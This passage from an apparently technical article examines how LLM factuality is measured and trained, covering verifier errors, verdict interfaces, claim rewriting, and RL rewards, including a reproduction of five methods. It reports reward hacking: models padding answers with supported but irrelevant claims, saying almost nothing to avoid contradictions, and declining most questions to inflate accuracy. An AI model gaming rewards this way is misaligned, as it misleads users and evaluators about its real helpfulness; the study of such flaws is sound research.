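If k and c are both 90% and the true precision is 95%, the reported precision is 86%, so the model appears to make almost three times as many errors as it does. With the same verifier, a true precision of 50% would be reported correctly, because the false rejections and false acceptances would cancel. As models improve, false rejections increasingly outnumber false acceptances, and the score underestimates the true precision by a wider margin.

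The verifier's mistakes also shrink the measured differences between models. A true difference of 10 points appears as 10 × (k + c − 1), or 8 points for this verifier. The FACTS grounding judges evaluate whole answers instead of claims, but the same formula applies. On the 320 labelled answers, GPT-5 accepted 73% of grounded answers and caught 68% of ungrounded ones, so it would shrink a 10-point difference to about 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash would shrink it to about 3.

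If k and c are known from human labels, a researcher can estimate the true precision:

P = (reported precision − 1 + c) / (k + c − 1)

This correction works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. A judge biased toward its own model family's writing has a higher k or a lower c for those answers, and can rank the wrong model first. Adding prompts doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the reported score, which doesn't account for the verifier's errors. The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of claims from each model and estimate the verifier's error rates separately for each one.

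When the verifier rejects a claim by mistake, both precision and recall fall, and F1@K falls with them. For the answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, a verifier with k and c of 90% would accept 16.4 claims on average, lowering F1@30 from 0.72 to about 0.66.

### What to report with a score

Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore. For example, in their results GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and declined 12% of requests, while ChatGPT wrote 37 claims and declined 16%. GPT-4 therefore gave users much more correct information at about the same error rate.

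A reader needs several other details to interpret or reproduce a score:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Evidence source and date | A true claim fails if the source doesn't mention it |
| Splitter and number of claims | Extra trivial claims raise precision |
| Abstentions | A model can avoid errors by declining hard questions |
| Treatment of irrelevant claims | They lowered PerplexityAI's FActScore by about 14 points |
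| Judge, prompt and threshold | Two sets of judges can differ by 16 points on the same answers |
| Judge's error rates against human labels | Without them, nobody can correct the score |
| K, for F1@K | Changing it can reverse a ranking |

A factual error rate also needs a clear unit. In a system card, the safety and performance report a developer publishes with a new model, the rate may be the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. The second figure can be several times the first, as in RAGTruth.

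## Acting on the verdicts: flagging, correcting and training

The more a system relies on its verifier, the more damage a wrong verdict can do. If an interface shows the verdict beside the claim, the reader can open the source and overrule the verdict. If a program deletes or rewrites the claim, the reader never sees the original. If a developer trains a model by rewarding it for passing the check, the verifier's mistakes can affect every answer the model writes afterwards.

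### Showing verdicts to a reader

Boonsanong and colleagues built a checking tool that colours each sentence of an answer red, orange or green according to its credibility score. A panel lists the sentence's claims, with the web passages for each claim, a verdict on each passage and the verifier's reasons. The reader can untick a passage, for example one about black tea when the claim is about Java tea, and the tool recalculates the score. Tests of the tool measured how accurate its verdicts were, but not what readers did with them.

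*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface that lists the claims in a chatbot's answers about scientific papers, links them to matching claims in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited model-written drafts, using this interface for one task and ordinary source citations for another. On average, they trusted the model less with the interface (3.68 out of 7) than with citations (4.22), but they kept about as much of the drafts. The similarity between the draft and the final text, where 1 means no changes, was 0.75 with the interface and 0.73 with citations.

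The similarity score is weak evidence that verdicts don't change behaviour. It measured changes to a separate draft, while the verdicts covered the chatbot's answers. It also depends on how many words changed, so correcting one false number barely affects it.

What an interface shows beside a claim also affects how quickly and accurately people can check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked information that a model had extracted from documents. They were about as accurate with retrieved passages as with the full source, and faster. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but made people less likely to notice errors. An interface should therefore show the passage that supports or refutes the claim, not just the verifier's explanation.

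Confidence labels can affect how accurate people think an answer is, even when the labels are wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Some answers carried a high-confidence or low-confidence indicator, assigned at random whether or not the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. In the same group, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The random indicators therefore affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did, although both effects were small.

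These labels showed the chatbot's confidence rather than a verifier's verdict, and participants saw only a screenshot. But false alarms may have a similar effect. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

### Removing or rewriting claims

A program that deletes every claim the verifier rejects also removes some correct ones. If 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported and the verifier correctly classifies 90% of both the supported and the unsupported claims, the program deletes, on average, 1.8 of the 2 unsupported claims and 1.8 of the 18 supported ones.

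Deleting a true claim can also make the rest of an answer misleading. If an answer states that a plant closed in 2020 and that it reopened in 2024, and the program wrongly removes the second claim, readers will think the plant is still closed.

Rewriting can preserve more of the answer when the evidence contains the correct value. When the evidence doesn't address the claim, the system has no replacement, so it can only soften the claim, remove it or look for more evidence. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) investigates the last option for medical questions, using a model's abstention to trigger a second check with more evidence.

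RARR, an early rewriting system from 2023, searches for evidence about a model's finished text, then edits the unsupported parts while changing as little else as possible. Chain-of-verification, also from 2023, has the model write and answer questions that check its own draft, then revise it.

Without outside evidence, this kind of revision can remove good claims along with bad ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* tests chain-of-verification on Qwen2.5-14B. On LongFact prompts, precision hardly changed (68.5% before, 67.6% after), but recall at 64 claims fell from 0.61 to 0.38. This version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have carried out the procedure badly.

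*Only Say What You Know* describes a 2026 system that uses verdicts on a model's reasoning to revise its answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results, and the system labels each step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, dropping or softening anything that depends on an unreliable step, and is not allowed to add new information.

Rewriting answers to delete claims that VeriScore rejected raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. However, VeriScore also graded the rewritten answers, so deleting true claims that it wrongly rejected also raises the score. About 4% of the rewritten answers contained something that the original answer and reasoning didn't fully support.

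The researchers then trained models on the rewritten answers, so that a model could label its own reasoning and leave out doubtful parts without a search. Across five benchmarks, average VeriScore F1 rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-8B to decline when it was likely to be wrong lowered its score to 30.2. Declining to give a long answer because a few claims are doubtful also discards the good claims.

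### Rewarding supported claims

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, uses VeriScore inside the reward function. An answer in the wrong format receives −1. Any other answer receives:

Reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

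- S is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. S / (1 + T) is close to factual precision, and the added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims.
- log(1 + S) rewards detail. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before.
- W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and useful.
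- λ and μ are weights chosen by the developer.

The relevance term was added to address a problem in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 prompts. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

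| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
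| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model's reward combines precision and relevance, with λ set to 0. Its precision was 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's, and it wrote 23% more supported claims. A reward with a small detail term and no relevance term produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the model learned to add general facts that didn't answer the question.

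Wrong verdicts also do harm in training. When the search misses the evidence for a true claim about an obscure subject, the reward discourages the model from making that claim. The researchers used different models as verifiers for training and for the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the model learns one verifier's quirks. But both verifiers count supported claims without checking whether they are relevant, so changing the verifier doesn't reveal when an answer is padded with irrelevant claims.

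### How the reward pays for length

Even with λ set to 0, S / (1 + T) favours longer answers, because the added 1 lowers a short answer's score more than a long one's.

| Supported claims | Precision | S / (1 + T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 26 of 30 | 87% | 0.84 |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 0.87 |

An answer with 27 of 30 claims supported scores higher than one with 9 of 10, although their precision is the same. Even an answer with 26 of 30 scores higher than the one with 9 of 10, despite its lower precision. The advantage of having more claims shrinks as answers get longer, and an answer with 54 of 60 scores only 0.89.

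Adding a claim raises the expected value of this term whenever the claim's chance of being supported exceeds S / (1 + T). A model can therefore always increase the term by adding a statement that is certain to be supported. Using S / T instead would remove the bonus for length, but adding safe statements would still raise the score of any answer that contained an error.

The incentive to pad is strongest when the model knows little about the subject. If it writes ten claims about an obscure person and the evidence supports two, the term is 0.18 (2 / 11). Adding 20 true statements about the person's profession raises the term to 0.71 (22 / 31). When μ is 0.1, the relevance term can subtract at most 0.1, so the model still gains from padding.

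### Rewarding answers without contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler reward, which is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the answer as a whole, so the system doesn't have to split it into claims.

This reward doesn't penalise a true claim just because the search missed its evidence. Adding true statements also can't make up for a mistake. If the evidence contradicts one of the ten claims about the obscure person, the reward is still 0 even if the model adds 20 true statements.

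The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The error rates are the shares of wrong claims in long answers and of wrong replies to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general requests.

| Training | Errors in long answers | Errors on short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore as the reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
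| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

After training with the new reward, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong replies fell from 71% to 27%, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. Chen and colleagues describe the competing reward only as VeriScore, so it may have lacked the relevance term.

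A model can exploit this reward by saying very little, since an answer with no claims contradicts nothing. Training produced short, uninformative answers when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, but a stronger penalty prevented this.

Verifier errors make the problem worse. If the verifier wrongly marks 1% of correct claims as contradicted, and these errors are independent, a fully correct answer with 30 claims loses its whole reward 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰), compared with 3% for one with three claims.

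Other researchers found smaller benefits. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training Qwen3-8B with either a VeriScore reward or a no-contradictions reward made little difference to its average VeriScore F1. The score was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the no-contradictions reward. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than six points. F1 also counts the amount of supported detail, so a model gets less credit for becoming more accurate by writing less.

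### Rewards that need no retrieval

Searching for evidence about every answer slows down training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* moves the search to a preparation stage:

1. The model answers each training question eight times.
2. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, after removal of duplicates and unimportant facts, become a checklist for the question.
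4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true.

During reinforcement learning, the reward combines recall, precision and truthfulness. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Precision counts only the checklist facts that the answer mentions, and is the share of those it gets right. Truthfulness is the small model's average rating of all the claims in the answer. The best setting gives truthfulness half the weight, and recall and precision a quarter each.

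Suppose a checklist has 20 facts, and an answer gets 12 right, contradicts 3 and leaves out 5. Its recall is 0.6 (12/20) and its precision is 0.8 (12/15). If its average truthfulness is 0.7, these scores contribute 0.70 to the reward (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7). The reward also includes smaller terms for length, format and general quality.

On Qwen2.5-14B, this raised FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%. LongFact precision rose only from 68.5% to 70.4%, but recall at 64 claims rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Each part of the reward corrected a fault in the other. Using only the truthfulness score raised FActScore to 69.6% but reduced recall on another benchmark, LongWiki, from 0.66 to 0.37. Using only the checklist scores gave high recall but slightly reduced precision on LongWiki.

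A reward computed without retrieval still depends on the verifier used to prepare the checklist. If that verifier wrongly accepts a claim, the claim stays on the checklist and earns the model a reward each time the model repeats it. The method also trains the model to express what it already knows rather than teaching it new facts.

### Reproducing five training methods

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five training methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which it calls FactGRPO. The researchers first tried each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of them.

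| Method | What training rewards | Result in the original setting |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A high share of supported claims | Beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies (published: 5.6), but its win rate for helpfulness was 37.7% instead of 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with good factuality scores | The released model gained 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and declining over being wrong | The released model's score rose as published, but it declined 93% of questions |
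| FactGRPO | Supported claims and relevance | Biography precision rose by 1.1 points (published: 21.2) with about a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | Correct short answers and appropriate refusals | Precision rose by 0.3 points (published for the version without retrieval: 1.2) |

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, attempting an answer scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excludes declined questions, but its correct answers fell from nine to two.

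The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and tested all the models on the same questions. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore scored the long ones.

| Model | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
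| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method clearly beat the original model. Two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH improved precision, but its biographies were only about three words long. FactGRPO raised F1@20 by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant with a slightly higher target for the number of claims.

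FAITH's short answers came mainly from the examples used before reinforcement learning. These examples reduced the average biography from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at that length during reinforcement learning. For the other methods too, the final training step added little to the changes the earlier examples had made.

The reproduction also confirmed that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term replied that it didn't know him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on S / (1 + T).

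There is less evidence that this training taught the model to pad its answers. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained a supported but irrelevant claim, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote long answers. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, the share of supported claims that were irrelevant rose slightly, from a fifth for the original model to a quarter for FactGRPO.

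### How the measurements affected the results

The researchers also tested how much the scores depended on how they measured factuality. Many of the measurement changes they tried affected the scores more than the training methods did.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting only relevant claims as supported | Precision of long answers fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
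| Using the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision of long biographies fell by about 20 points, and the ranking changed |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o as the judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed |
| Extracting the claims again | Fewer than half of the answers produced an identical list |
| Excluding answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rose from 10% to 78% |

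The choice of evidence affected whether a method seemed to work. FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the original model's when claims were checked against Wikipedia, but slightly lower when they were checked against web search. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so many true claims probably failed the Wikipedia check.

For the human audit, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 extracted items. In 78% of the cases they compared, they agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim. VeriScore matched 84% of the labels on which they agreed, but these were probably the easier claims. The researchers confirmed 99% of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones, so the relevance filter removed too many relevant claims. They also judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims.

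The original tests covered several models, including one with 70 billion parameters for FLAME. The comparison on the same questions was in English and used only one 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained once with each method. They adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and several methods received much less training than in the original work. FactGRPO, for example, had 400 steps instead of about 3,700. The lack of clear gains in this comparison therefore doesn't mean the methods would fail with larger models or full training.
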